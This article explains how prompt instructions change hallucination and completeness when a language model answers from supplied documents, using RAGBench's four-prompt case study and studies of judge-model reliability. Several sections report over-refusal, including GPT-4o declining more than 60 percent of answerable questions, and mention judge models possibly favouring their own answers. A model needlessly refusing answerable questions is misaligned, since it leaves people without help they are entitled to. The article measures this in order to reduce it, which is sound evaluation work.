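# How prompt wording changes hallucination and completeness when a language model answers from supplied documents

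## What grounded question answering is and which parts of a prompt steer it

In grounded question answering, a language model answers a question from documents supplied with it. Organisations use it when answers must come from particular documents, such as a car manual, a contract, a financial report or a set of benefit rules. The model receives the documents, the question and any instructions as a single text, called the prompt. The instructions are the easiest part of such a system to change. Their wording affects how often the model states something the documents do not contain and how much of the relevant information the answer includes.

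In an invented example, a town's benefits office has an assistant on its website that answers from the office's policy pages. A resident types, "We are a couple. How much heating allowance do we get, and how long do we have to appeal if you turn us down?" The assistant finds two passages. One sets the allowance at 240 euros per winter for a single person and 310 euros for a household of two or more, which the office pays in two instalments, in November and February. The other gives the application period and the papers applicants must enclose. Neither passage mentions appeals.

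### What goes into the prompt

The two passages are the context, the usual name for documents or passages supplied with a question. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a system searches a collection for passages and gives them to a model as context. Simon Willison (2023) described how developers can do this in *How to implement Q&A against your documentation with GPT3, embeddings and Datasette*. The software searches the documentation, joins the best extracts into one block of text, adds a request to answer the question from that text, and sends it all to the model. Willison's search used embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers (1,536 in this case) that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software compares the question's list with those of all the stored passages and takes the closest.

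A search of this kind ranks passages by closeness to the question but does not check whether any of them contains the answer, and even the closest passages may be far from the question. Context is sufficient when it contains enough information to answer. The benefits office's two passages are sufficient for the amount but not for the appeal deadline. Context can also be misleading, pointing to a wrong answer because it is false or because it concerns another person, place or time. Here, a passage about the neighbouring town's heating allowance would be misleading.

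Besides the context, the model has parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can state without any documents. The name comes from the model's parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. OpenAI's tutorial *Question answering using embeddings-based search* (2022, since revised) compares the weights to long-term memory and the supplied text to open notes in an exam. The comparison also shows why the two sources are hard to tell apart. A student with open notes still remembers earlier reading, and the finished exam may not show which sentences came from the notes and which from memory.

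Developers usually put their standing instructions into a system prompt, a text that precedes the user's messages and stays the same from one question to the next. Three sorts of instruction bear on how the model treats documents:

- A restriction instruction tells the model to answer only from the context.
- A refusal instruction tells or permits the model to say that the context is insufficient.
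- A chain-of-thought request asks the model to write out its reasoning before or with the answer.

The position of instructions in a prompt matters as well as their wording, and the advice on it differs between models. For GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* recommends putting the instructions both before and after a long context. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* recommends putting the main request and the most important restrictions last, because the model may drop a prohibition that comes too early in a complex prompt.

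### Four prompts and what each might return

*RAGBench* (Friel, Belyi and Sanyal, 2024), a collection of about 100,000 examples for evaluating RAG systems, includes a small case study that compares four prompts. Each prompt gives the model something the previous one lacked. The answers in the table are invented to illustrate what can happen at the benefits office.

| Prompt | What the model receives | A possible answer |
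|---|---|---|
| Question alone | The resident's question and nothing else | "Heating allowances usually depend on income. Couples often get between 200 and 500 euros. You normally have 30 days to appeal." |
| Bare request | The passages, the question, and a request to answer using them | "As a couple you get 310 euros per winter. You have 30 days to appeal." |
| Restriction and refusal | The passages and the question, with an instruction to use the documents, a ban on making things up, and a set sentence for cases where information is missing | "The documents are missing some of the information required to answer the question." |
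| Restriction, refusal and chain of thought | The same, with a request to reason step by step and quote where necessary | "The allowance page gives 310 euros for a household of two or more, and a couple is such a household. The office pays it in November and February. No passage mentions appeals, so I cannot give you the deadline." |

None of these outcomes is certain. A model given the restriction and refusal prompt may well give the 310 euros and then say that the deadline is missing, which is what the resident needs. A model that reasons step by step may arrive at an invented deadline. How often each outcome occurs has to be measured, and the case study ran all four prompts on the same 100 questions.

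The answers differ in completeness, the share of the relevant information in the context that an answer uses. The answer to the bare request gets the amount right but is incomplete if the payment dates count as relevant. The set refusal sentence uses none of the relevant information.

Two details of the original wording limit what a comparison can show. First, the restriction is mild. Friel and colleagues told the model to use the information in the documents and not to make up an answer, but they didn't use the word "only", and the one line that seems to forbid outside material is missing a word ("Don't quote not in the documents"). OpenAI's example for GPT-4.1 is much firmer. It begins "Only use the documents" and requires a fixed refusal even if the user insists on an answer. Second, the restriction and refusal prompt differs from the bare request in several ways at once, including an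 opening line that casts the model as a chatbot, so a difference in results between the two prompts cannot show whether the restriction or the permission to refuse caused it.

The effect of a chain-of-thought instruction depends on the kind of model. Developers train reasoning models to produce a chain of reasoning without being asked. OpenAI says GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, since it produces no internal chain of thought before it answers, and recommends prompting it to think aloud. A reasoning model already does this, at least in part, so a benefit measured on an older model may not carry over.

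### Unsupported is not the same as false

People use "hallucination" to mean either a statement that the context does not support or a statement that is false. The two often coincide, but either can occur without the other.

If national law does give the resident 30 days to appeal, "You have 30 days to appeal" is true, but the office's passages still do not support it. Now suppose the council raised the rate for couples to 330 euros in January and nobody updated the page. "A couple gets 310 euros" is then false, even though the context fully supports it.

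In grounded question answering, hallucination means the first error, a statement that the context does not support, even if it is true. Faithfulness is the degree to which the context supports what an answer states, again regardless of truth. Support matters even when the resident only wants the real deadline, because the office cannot check a sentence that has no source in its pages, and a model that supplies 30 days from general knowledge where the deadline is 30 days will probably supply 30 days where the deadline is 14. The two errors also have different remedies. An instruction can discourage the model from adding a deadline, but if the council has changed a rate, someone has to correct the page, because no general instruction about using the documents can supply the new rate.

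Some applications don't need to treat a true statement as a fault when the supplied documents don't support it. Besides its strict wording, OpenAI's guide offers one that lets the model use some of its own knowledge when the question calls for it and the model is confident. This looser wording is probably better for a tutor that explains a textbook chapter, but probably not for a benefits office, because residents will act on the deadline the model gives them.

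Ridder and Schilling (2024), in *The HalluRAG Dataset*, likewise judge a statement by its grounding and not by its accuracy. They define a hallucination in the broadest sense as a statement with no basis in either the training data or the context, and a closed-domain hallucination as one with no basis in the supplied context. If the model had learned the 30-day deadline in training, the deadline could still be a closed-domain hallucination, but not one in the broadest sense. Outsiders can rarely find out what a model learned, so Ridder and Schilling wrote their questions from Wikipedia sentences whose references all dated from after 22 February 2024, too late for the models under test to have seen them. They asked each question twice, once with the relevant passage in the context and once with unrelated text.

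A judge model, a language model that scores another model's answers, can also blur the distinction between unsupported and false claims. The instructions for RAGBench's judge, GPT-4, include a special label for sentences that correctly state a well-known fact, such as a mathematical formula. With this label, the judge can accept a true sentence that came from outside the documents. That seems sensible for a formula, but it is less clear how the judge should treat an appeal deadline that many people know.

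### Why a refusal can be faithful and useless

Abstention means declining to answer because the information is missing or unreliable. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) use the word more broadly in their survey, *Know Your Limits*, to include refusals for safety reasons. They also treat abstention as a matter of degree. A model can abstain fully, or it can abstain partially, for instance by saying that it cannot answer and then offering a guess.

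The set refusal sentence in the table is correct, since the documents do lack the deadline, but it doesn't help a couple who could have learned that they will get 310 euros. If they had asked only about the amount, the same sentence would have been an over-refusal, which means abstaining even though the context contains the answer.

A faithfulness score alone does not measure this loss. RAGBench instructs its judge to count a sentence as supported if it says the context lacks the information needed to answer. An assistant that gave every resident this response could therefore get a perfect faithfulness score. HalluRAG has nearly the opposite rule. It generally counts a sentence as hallucinated if it gives no clear answer when the relevant passage was in the prompt. Two published "hallucination rates" may therefore differ simply because only one includes needless refusals. Reporting completeness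 alongside faithfulness shows this difference.

### Why models fill gaps

Language models first learn to predict the next words in large amounts of text, and developers then train them to give answers that people find helpful. Both stages favour a plausible reply. In ordinary text, a question about a deadline is more likely to be followed by a deadline than by a remark that the relevant page is missing. The model can draw a deadline from its parametric knowledge because its training text covered many benefit schemes and their appeal periods.

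In an early experiment, Willison used GPT-3 to answer questions from some 3,000 posts on his own blog. Asked about the big grey box at the top of a utility pole, the model replied that it was probably a transformer and explained what transformers do, though the blog had never covered the subject. Asked for unconventional uses of GitHub Actions, a tool for automating software tasks, the model listed six, two of which Willison had never written about. The second case is more troublesome for a reader because the additions appear in the same numbered list as material from the blog. Neither answer violated the prompt, which asked only for an answer "given the above context" and included no instruction for cases where the context didn't contain one.

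Newer models still need safeguards against ungrounded answers. Google warns that Gemini 3 may answer from its own knowledge when that conflicts with the context, and may produce plausible but incorrect information to satisfy a request.

Still, models sometimes decline to answer when they lack information. In OpenAI's tutorial, GPT-4o received a question about medals at the 2024 Olympics with no documents and declined on the ground that its training data ended in October 2023. Wen and colleagues report that further training on examples of abstention improves a model's ability to abstain, but that several studies found it also increases incorrect refusals. So when a prompt doesn't specify what to do if information is missing, one model may invent an answer and another may refuse.

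### Where the refusal instruction comes from

Researchers were testing for unanswerable questions before anyone wrote such prompts for chat models. TechQA, a 2020 dataset of questions from IBM's technical forums, deliberately includes some that its documents do not answer. The instruction to admit when the documents lack an answer then spread through the default prompts of early RAG libraries. On 2 January 2023, *Prompt engineering for question answering with LangChain* (dzlab, 2023) quoted a LangChain template with the line "If you don't know the answer, just say that you don't know." That line is still in the default question-answering prompt that LangChain documents in its "classic" package.

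Read literally, that line is about what the model knows, not what the documents contain. A model that has learned a typical appeal period can follow it and still give the resident 30 days. OpenAI's tutorial ties the refusal more closely to the text, with "If the answer cannot be found, write 'I don't know.'" LlamaIndex, another RAG library, does the reverse of LangChain's default. The template in its *Completion Prompts Customization* restricts the model to "the context information and not prior knowledge" but includes no instruction for when the context is insufficient.

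There is some evidence that such differences matter. Ridder and Schilling compared a lightly edited LangChain prompt, which included the "don't know" line but didn't restrict the model to the passages, with two longer prompts that also included that restriction. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, 31 to 41 percent of sentences counted as hallucinated under the LangChain prompt, depending on the numerical precision at which the model ran, and 13 to 18 percent under the other two. These rates include needless refusals, and the longer prompts differ in much besides the restriction, so the gap shows that wording matters but not which words made the difference.

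People also complained early on about the opposite problem, that a model sometimes refused to answer even though it had the information. Bratanic (2023) reported this on 24 May 2023 in *Update Cypher QA prompt*, a change to LangChain's prompt for answering from graph databases. Bratanic fixed the problem by rewording the prompt, after several versions with fewer instructions had failed.

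## Measuring hallucination, completeness and refusals before changing the prompt

Bratanic reworded a prompt to stop needless refusals, but such a change can also bring back invented answers. Anyone who edits a prompt therefore needs to measure how often both errors occur under the old wording, and then under the new wording with the same questions and documents. These rates are simple ratios, but the labels used to calculate them are harder to get right because a judge model usually assigns them.

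### The four RAGBench measures

Friel and colleagues compute three of RAGBench's four measures by counting sentences in the context. D is the whole context, R is the set of its sentences that help answer the question, and U is the set that the answer uses. Len is the number of sentences in a set, and R ∩ U contains the sentences in both R and U.

- Relevance = Len(R) / Len(D)
- Utilisation = Len(U) / Len(D)
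- Completeness = Len(R ∩ U) / Len(R)

The fourth measure, adherence, is another name for faithfulness. Each answer gets a single label, "yes" if the context supports every part of it and "no" otherwise. The hallucination rate is the share of answers labelled "no".

Suppose the benefits office's two passages contain ten sentences, and the couple asks only how much they will get and how the office pays it. Four sentences are relevant: the rate for a household of two or more, the payment in two instalments, the months, and a rule that the office pays into one bank account per household. The assistant replies, "You will get 310 euros in two instalments, in November and February." This reply uses three of the four relevant sentences. Relevance is 4/10 = 0.4, utilisation is 3/10 = 0.3, completeness is 3/4 = 0.75, and adherence is "yes".

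If the answer dropped the months and mentioned the 240 euros for a single person instead, it would still use three sentences, so utilisation would stay at 0.3, but completeness would fall to 2/4 = 0.5. If the original answer also included the sentence "The money arrives on the first of the month", adherence would change to "no" and completeness would stay at 0.75.

Completeness doesn't penalize an answer for ignoring part of a question that the documents don't cover. The couple's original question also asked about appeals, but the passages contain no sentence about them, so an answer that ignores that half of the question can still score 1. If the context contains nothing relevant, the formula divides by zero, so completeness cannot score questions that the documents don't answer.

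An answer fails adherence if even one sentence is unsupported. If every sentence has a 2 percent chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, about 4 percent of two-sentence answers fail, compared with about 18 percent of ten-sentence answers. A prompt that makes answers longer can therefore raise the hallucination rate even if individual sentences are as reliable as before. *Ragas* (2023) describes an automatic method for scoring RAG systems in which a language model breaks the answer into short statements and checks each against the context. The score is the share of statements that are supported. An answer with nine supported statements out of ten scores 0.9 by this method but fails adherence in RAGBench.

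### Two rates for refusals

Under RAGBench's rules, a model that always refuses has a hallucination rate of zero and a completeness of zero, so only the completeness score reveals the problem. But completeness also falls when a model answers too briefly, so a low average doesn't distinguish refusals from overly brief answers.

Two more rates separate these cases. Measuring them requires sorting the test questions beforehand into those the documents answer and those they don't. The first rate is the share of unanswerable questions that the model answers anyway. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) calls it "hallucination when should abstain". The second, the false-abstention rate, is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains.

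The table shows results for four hypothetical assistants, each given 70 answerable and 30 unanswerable questions. In this example, the documents fully support every answer the assistants give to an answerable question.

| Behaviour | Hallucination rate, all 100 questions | Answers when it should abstain | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Answers everything | 30% | 100% | 0% |
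| Refuses 27 unanswerable and 7 answerable questions | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Refuses 27 unanswerable and 42 answerable questions | 3% | 10% | 60% |

The last two assistants have the same hallucination rate, but one is far less useful. GPT-4o behaved much like the assistant in the last row when *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested models on short passages with deliberately introduced flaws. It failed to refuse in only 4.3 percent of the cases that called for refusal, but it also refused more than 60 percent of the answerable questions. The answerable questions also had slight flaws, but a competent model should be able to resolve them.

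The false-abstention rate depends on which questions count as answerable. Setiawan counts only those that the model answers correctly from good passages, to avoid penalising it for abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. But correctness is judged using the prompt with a refusal instruction, which is itself under test, so that prompt's false-abstention rate with good passages is zero by construction. Yet adding the refusal instruction reduced the share of questions answered from good passages from 91.7 to 79.3 percent, and nearly half of the lost answers had been correct. It is safer to have a person decide which questions the documents answer, without looking at any model's output.

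Someone also has to decide what counts as abstaining. Suppose the assistant tells the couple, "This allowance cannot be appealed." A lenient judge might count this as a refusal because it gives no deadline, but it makes a claim that the office's pages don't support. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, call this a premise denial. They asked 27 models about items added to Minecraft after the date of the supplied documents, such as copper horse armour. One model replied that the armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and so gave no protection. Thakur and colleagues count only an admission of missing knowledge as a correct abstention. When they also counted premise denials, their findings about retrieval held, but those about reasoning and newer models changed.

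Partial refusals also need a scoring rule. If an answer gives the 310 euros but says the appeal deadline is missing, a judge limited to the labels "answered" and "abstained" will misdescribe it. Judging the amount and the deadline separately avoids this problem.

### How a judge model assigns the labels

GPT-4 labelled the RAGBench examples. It received the question, the documents and the answer, with a key before each sentence, such as "0a" for a sentence in a document. Its instructions, in order, were to:

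1. explain which documents help with the question, and list the relevant sentences while ignoring the answer;
2. examine the answer's claims one by one, and only then decide whether the documents support the answer as a whole;
3. give the supporting document sentences for each sentence of the answer;
4. list all the document sentences that the answer used.

Friel and colleagues then compared the verdict on each whole answer with the verdicts on its sentences. When these contradicted each other, GPT-4 labelled the example again, up to three times. Fewer than 2 percent of examples still had contradictory verdicts after that, mostly because the documents only partly supported a sentence. Partly supported sentences count as hallucinations.

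RAGBench's case study shows how noisy these labels can be. The questions and passages stay the same across prompts, so relevance should too. With one search method that returned two passages per question, average relevance ranged from 0.75 to 0.83 across eight combinations of prompt and model, a spread that only the judge can have caused. Completeness has the relevant sentences in its denominator, so a completeness gap of a few points between two prompts may also be noise.

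The judge can also only estimate which sentences an answer used, because it receives only the finished text. In the same case study, answers that models wrote without any documents scored between 0.47 and 0.70 for completeness, presumably because the models had already learned some of what the passages contained. Completeness therefore measures overlap with the relevant sentences, wherever the information came from, and a score of 0.6 is weak evidence that a model used the documents.

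Judges also differ in whether they check for support or only for contradictions. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had GPT-4o-mini answer 250 biomedical questions with and without passages. The answers without passages got the highest faithfulness score, 0.978, against about 0.9 for the others, because an empty context contains nothing to contradict. RAGBench's judge checked answers written without documents against passages the model had not been given, and marked 79 to 95 percent of the answers as hallucinated.

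A judge can also check whether an answer is true when the evaluator wanted to know whether the documents support it, or the reverse. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) compared judges' verdicts with a person's labels of factual correctness for 900 answers. For most combinations of judge and answering model, the judge agreed with the person more when told to check correctness than when told to check support from a reference answer. For grounded question answering, the judge and the human labellers should both check whether the documents support the answer.

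### What RAGBench's 93 percent agreement hides

Friel and colleagues checked GPT-4's adherence labels against human labels from *DelucionQA* (Sadat, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a set of answers to questions about a Jeep manual. Crowd workers had marked each sentence of an answer as supported by the context, in conflict with it, or neither. An answer counted as hallucinated if at least one sentence was marked "conflicted" or "neither".

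GPT-4 agreed with the human verdict on 76 percent of answers. Friel and colleagues then removed all answers containing a sentence labeled "neither", and agreement rose to 93 percent, the figure in the main text of their paper. They removed these answers because "neither" sentences were often harmless filler, such as "Here are the steps:", or statements that the manual didn't mention something, and RAGBench's rules accept both. But "neither" is also the correct label for an invented detail on a subject the context never mentions. For example, if the benefits pages don't mention appeals, "You have 30 days to appeal" doesn't contradict them, so the correct label is "neither".

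The test set of Sadat and colleagues has 671 answers, 252 hallucinated and 419 clean, and the removal left 421. All the clean answers stayed in because they contain only supported sentences, so just two of the remaining answers were hallucinated. A judge that passed every answer without reading it would have agreed with the crowd workers on 419 of the 421, or 99.5 percent. GPT-4's 93 percent agreement therefore shows that it rarely fails a clean answer, but almost nothing about how often it catches a hallucinated one.

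The lower figure is more informative. Together, the two percentages imply that GPT-4 passed about half of the 252 answers the crowd workers marked as hallucinated. Some of those were surely the harmless kind, but it would be rash to assume that all were.

Percentages like these mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Its formula is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e). Here p_o is the share of answers on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck alone, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The judge that passes everything would get a kappa of 0 on the 421 answers.

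Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models on a benchmark in which the judge picks the better of two answers. For every judge, raw agreement with people exceeded kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, by 34 to 41 percentage points. A similar gap appears in grounded question answering. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two judge models scored 220 answers for faithfulness and agreed on 78.2 percent of them, but kappa was 0.353.

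There is less evidence for the completeness measure. Friel and colleagues labelled by hand which sentences were relevant and which were used in 40 examples. GPT-4 agreed with their labels on 94 percent of sentences for use but only 78 percent for relevance, and measuring completeness requires both labels.

### A judge checked by hand, then replaced

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge on three-part questions. The documents sometimes covered only one or two of the parts, and the judge gave a verdict on each part. In each of three rounds, Mohammadi labelled 30 parts without seeing the judge's verdicts.

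| Round | Verdicts available to the judge | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None for "answered, but with an added claim" | 28 of 30 | 0.89 |
| 2 | The added-claim verdict included | 18 of 30 | 0.45 |
| 3 | The same, with clearer rules | 20 of 30 | 0.52 |

Both disagreements in the first round were over answers with an extra claim, so Mohammadi added the new verdict. Agreement then fell sharply, with twelve disagreements in the second round. Five were Mohammadi's own mistakes, three were added claims that the judge had missed, and four were borderline cases, such as advice or strengthened wording. The clearer rules did not count a paraphrase as an added claim, for instance, but did count changing "may" to "will". A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, agreed with Mohammadi on 22 of 30 in the third round.

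The samples are small, each round used different answers, and the only human labeller also wrote the rules. Still, the disagreements make sense, because it is easy to see whether the assistant answered the question about the allowance and much harder to decide whether its answer was slightly more definite than the allowance page. A high overall agreement figure may come entirely from the easy cases.

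Mohammadi also tried the faithfulness score from *Ragas* on 20 of the hand-labelled answers. Every answer scored below perfect, including the five that Mohammadi considered clean, and no cut-off separated good answers from bad. The score counted advice, arithmetic on supplied figures and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported, although RAGBench accepts that last statement. A refusal instruction that works could therefore lower the Ragas score.

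In one comparison, changing the judge eliminated one model's lead over another. Mohammadi compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by the share of parts that each model either answered from the documents alone or correctly left unanswered. With Haiku as the judge, Haiku scored 0.54 and Llama 0.44 (95 percent interval for the difference, 0.01 to 0.19). When Sonnet rescored the same answers, Haiku scored 0.30 and Llama 0.32.

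Haiku may have favoured its own answers, but it was also lenient towards Llama's, and the two effects can't be separated in this data. Muhamed and colleagues found that models approved 91.0 percent of the test cases they had written and 82.1 percent of other models' cases, although Claude 4 Sonnet was stricter with its own cases. The simplest precaution is to use a judge other than the model under test, and to score the answers again with a judge from another developer.

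Asking one judge several times helps much less, because it tends to repeat its errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), a small Qwen3 judge was right on 46.3 percent of a difficult set of comparisons with one vote and 48.2 percent with five.

### Using hand labels to correct the judge

Hand-labelled answers can show that a judge is unreliable, and they can also be used to correct its rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes. Correcting a hallucination rate requires two numbers from the hand-labelled set: s, the share of hallucinated answers that the judge catches, and f, the share of clean answers that it wrongly flags. If the judge flags a share p of all answers, the estimated true rate is (p − f) / (s − f).

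Suppose a judge catches half of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 7 percent of the clean ones, which is roughly what the Jeep figures imply for GPT-4. If it flags 20 percent of answers under the old prompt and 10 percent under the new one, the estimated true hallucination rates are 30 and 7 percent. The uncorrected figures would understate the improvement, showing a drop of 10 percentage points instead of about 23.

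This calculation assumes the judge makes the same kinds of error under both prompts, which may not be true. A refusal instruction produces more statements about missing information, and a judge that mishandles those will flag more clean answers under the new prompt. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing one set of labels between models without justification. The same caution makes sense for prompts, so the hand-labelled set should include answers from both prompts.

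Anyone tuning a judge's prompt should also hold back some labelled examples to test it on. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tuned a judge prompt with DeepSeek V4 Pro on 540 hand-labelled examples. DeepSeek's weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.555 on those examples and 0.350 on 108 new ones. Another judge, Kimi, stayed at 0.71 with the same prompt.

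### What to record for every run

A later comparison is only possible if the records allow someone to score the old answers again. For each run, keep:

- the full prompt, the model version, its settings and the date;
- each question with the passages the model actually received, and a person's decision on whether they are sufficient;
- every answer in full, including refusals;
- the judge's model version, instructions and complete output, with the number of verdicts that the software could not read and how it treated them;
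- the counts behind the hallucination rate, the rate of answering when the model should abstain, and the false-abstention rate, plus average completeness on answerable questions;
- the rules for partial refusals and premise denials;
- the judge's agreement with hand labels for each verdict, with kappa and the number of labels.

Unreadable verdicts can spoil a result. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which two judges debated, the software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and did not log how often this happened. Accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points during the debates, so nobody could tell how much of that rise came from the debating.

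A model can answer the same prompt differently on different days, even when its settings do not change. Temperature controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words, and people often set it to zero to make results repeatable. Mohammadi found that a temperature of zero gave similar answers within a day but not between days. In one case, nine of ten runs led to the same verdicts, and six days later all three new runs gave the opposite answer. If the old prompt ran last week and the new one runs today, the wording may not be what caused the difference between them, so it is better to run both on the same day and several times per question.

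## Four prompts compared on the same 100 questions

RAGBench's case study tested four prompts on the same 100 questions, using two models from 2024 and four ways of choosing passages. Friel and colleagues first posted the paper in June 2024 and added the case study in a January 2025 revision. They meant the case study to illustrate their measures, not to find the best prompt, but it has the advantage of reporting hallucination and completeness side by side.

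### The questions, passages and models

Friel and colleagues took 100 questions about general world knowledge and 2,512 passages from *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 model answers in which people had marked hallucinations word by word. They did not use those answers or markings. For each question, they searched the passages.

Two search methods retrieved the passages. TF-IDF scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval compares embeddings and so matches by meaning. Each method returned either two or four passages, which made four retrieval settings.

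The dense search found more relevant material than TF-IDF. With two passages, about 80 percent of the sentences it returned helped to answer the question, compared with 64 percent for TF-IDF. With four passages, the shares fell to 58 percent for the dense search and 46 percent for TF-IDF.

The models were GPT-3.5-turbo and the stronger GPT-4o. Two models, four prompts and four retrieval settings make 32 combinations, so the 100 questions produced 3,200 answers. GPT-4 labelled all of them.

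### What each prompt told the model

The first prompt contained only the question. The second, the bare request, contained the instruction "Answer the question using the provided context", followed by the passages and the question. It had no instruction for cases where the passages didn't contain the answer.

The third, called the refusal prompt below, was much longer. It began with a statement that the model was a chatbot and would receive one or more documents, followed by an instruction to use the information in them. If the documents did not provide enough information, the model had to reply that they were "missing some of the information". The prompt also included the garbled line about quoting and ended with "Don't try to make up an answer."

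With so many changes from the bare request, a difference in results can't be attributed to the refusal instruction alone. The set sentence may also encourage the model to either answer in full or refuse entirely, because it mentions missing information but includes no instruction to give the part of the answer that the documents contain.

The fourth prompt was the third plus one sentence, which asked the model to "Think step by step and explain your reasoning" and to quote the documents when necessary. Because only that sentence changed, this is the cleanest of the three comparisons, but the quotations alone might account for some of the effect.

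### Results averaged over the four retrieval settings

Friel and colleagues published a separate result for each of the 32 combinations. The table averages them for each prompt and model.

| Prompt | Hallucinated answers, GPT-3.5 | Hallucinated answers, GPT-4o | Completeness, GPT-3.5 | Completeness, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 91% | 87% | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Bare request | 15% | 15% | 0.68 | 0.81 |
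| Restriction and refusal | 5% | 8% | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Restriction, refusal and chain of thought | 10% | 4% | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Supplying documents, with only a request to use them, reduced hallucination from about 90 percent to 15, by far the largest drop. But the 90 percent in the first row doesn't measure how many answers were false, because the judge checked those answers against passages the model had never seen.

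GPT-4o received the same 100 question-only prompts in every retrieval setting, yet its hallucination rate ranged from 79 percent when the judge checked its answers against four dense passages to 95 percent with two TF-IDF passages. Some of that gap may be random variation in the answers or the labels. Most of it probably comes from the passages, since the judge can find more support in four good passages than in two poor ones.

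The refusal prompt reduced hallucination further, to 5 percent for GPT-3.5 and 8 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5's answers stayed almost as complete, but GPT-4o's completeness fell from 0.81 to 0.58. It fell in all four settings, by 0.18 to 0.26. Noise in the judge's labels is unlikely to explain this drop, because the judge's relevance scores for the same passages never varied by more than 0.08.

GPT-4o scored higher for completeness without any documents (0.65) than with documents and the refusal prompt. But the completeness score also counts general knowledge that happens to match the passages, and 87 percent of the answers written without documents contained something the passages didn't support, so the higher score is not a reason to leave the documents out.

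Adding the request for step-by-step reasoning restored about 85 percent of the completeness that GPT-4o had lost and cut its hallucination rate from 8 to 4 percent. GPT-3.5's completeness also rose, from 0.67 to 0.75, but its hallucination rate increased from 5 to 10 percent.

On these averages, GPT-4o did better with the fourth prompt than with the third on both measures. With GPT-3.5, one of the two prompts produced fewer hallucinations and the other produced more complete answers. A benefits office using GPT-3.5 would probably have preferred the refusal prompt, since an invented deadline can make a resident lose the right to appeal, while a missing detail may only require a phone call.

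### Where the table qualifies the paper's summary

Friel and colleagues call it curious that GPT-3.5 hallucinated more when prompted with chain of thought. It hallucinated more than with the refusal prompt in all four settings, but less than with the bare request in three settings and equally often in the fourth.

They suggest that the increase may reflect GPT-3.5's limited ability to reason about complex concepts. Answer length is a simpler possible explanation. If the written reasoning doubled the number of sentences, the rate could rise from 5 to about 10 percent even if each sentence were as reliable as before. This is a guess, because the results table doesn't include answer lengths. Length also can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4o's answers presumably grew longer too and its rate fell.

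The paper also concludes that asking for step-by-step reasoning leads to more complete answers that use more of the context. This is true of GPT-3.5, but GPT-4o gave its most complete answers to the bare request in every setting, with the chain-of-thought prompt second.

As the paper reports, GPT-4o with the chain-of-thought prompt had the lowest average hallucination rate. But GPT-3.5 with the refusal prompt did equally well in both two-passage settings, so the stronger model and the longer prompt helped little there.

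### The refusal prompt helped most when the search was poor

The averages hide a large difference between the two search methods. This table counts hallucinated answers out of 200 for each method, combining the runs with two and four passages.

| Prompt | TF-IDF, GPT-3.5 | TF-IDF, GPT-4o | Dense, GPT-3.5 | Dense, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 37 | 42 | 21 | 18 |
| Restriction and refusal | 9 | 13 | 12 | 19 |
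| Restriction, refusal and chain of thought | 23 | 6 | 16 | 9 |

With TF-IDF, the refusal prompt cut GPT-4o's hallucinated answers from 42 to 13. Most of this drop came from the setting with two passages, where the number fell from 29 to 8. With dense retrieval, the prompt didn't reduce hallucinated answers (18 before, 19 after), but GPT-4o's completeness still fell from 0.82 to 0.57.

A likely reason is that the poorer search more often returned passages without the answer. GPT-4o then answered from its parametric knowledge under the bare request, while the refusal prompt let it decline. Better passages made this situation less common. Two hundred answers can't rule out a small benefit from the refusal prompt with dense retrieval, but the loss of completeness is clear.

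If this pattern holds elsewhere, a refusal instruction that a team adds while its search is poor can become less useful once the search improves. The instruction would still make answers less complete but would prevent fewer hallucinations, so the team should test it again after any large change to the search.

The pattern was weaker for GPT-3.5. The refusal prompt reduced its hallucinated answers by 28 with TF-IDF but by only 9 with dense retrieval.

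Across the three prompts that supplied documents, answers were less complete with four passages than with two in 11 of 12 comparisons. If the passages were about equally long, four contained roughly 40 percent more relevant sentences than two, so an answer had to cover more to earn the same score. The lower scores don't necessarily mean that the extra passages confused the models. Completeness scores for a prompt tested with two passages also can't be compared with scores for one tested with four.

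### Did GPT-4o refuse whole questions?

GPT-4o may well have scored lower on completeness because it often gave the set refusal and nothing else. The case study did not count refusals, however, and shorter answers to every question could produce the same average.

For this explanation to account for the drop in average completeness from 0.81 to 0.58, GPT-4o would have had to refuse about an additional 28 percent of the questions. This estimate assumes that every whole refusal scored zero for completeness and that GPT-4o's other answers stayed as complete as under the bare request.

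Other studies suggest that a rate of this size is possible. GPT-4o needlessly refused more than twice as often in RefusalBench, though on deliberately flawed passages. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested 12 models with up to 32 billion parameters, instructing them to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The model with the highest rate of needless refusals refused 29.7 percent of the questions that the documents did answer.

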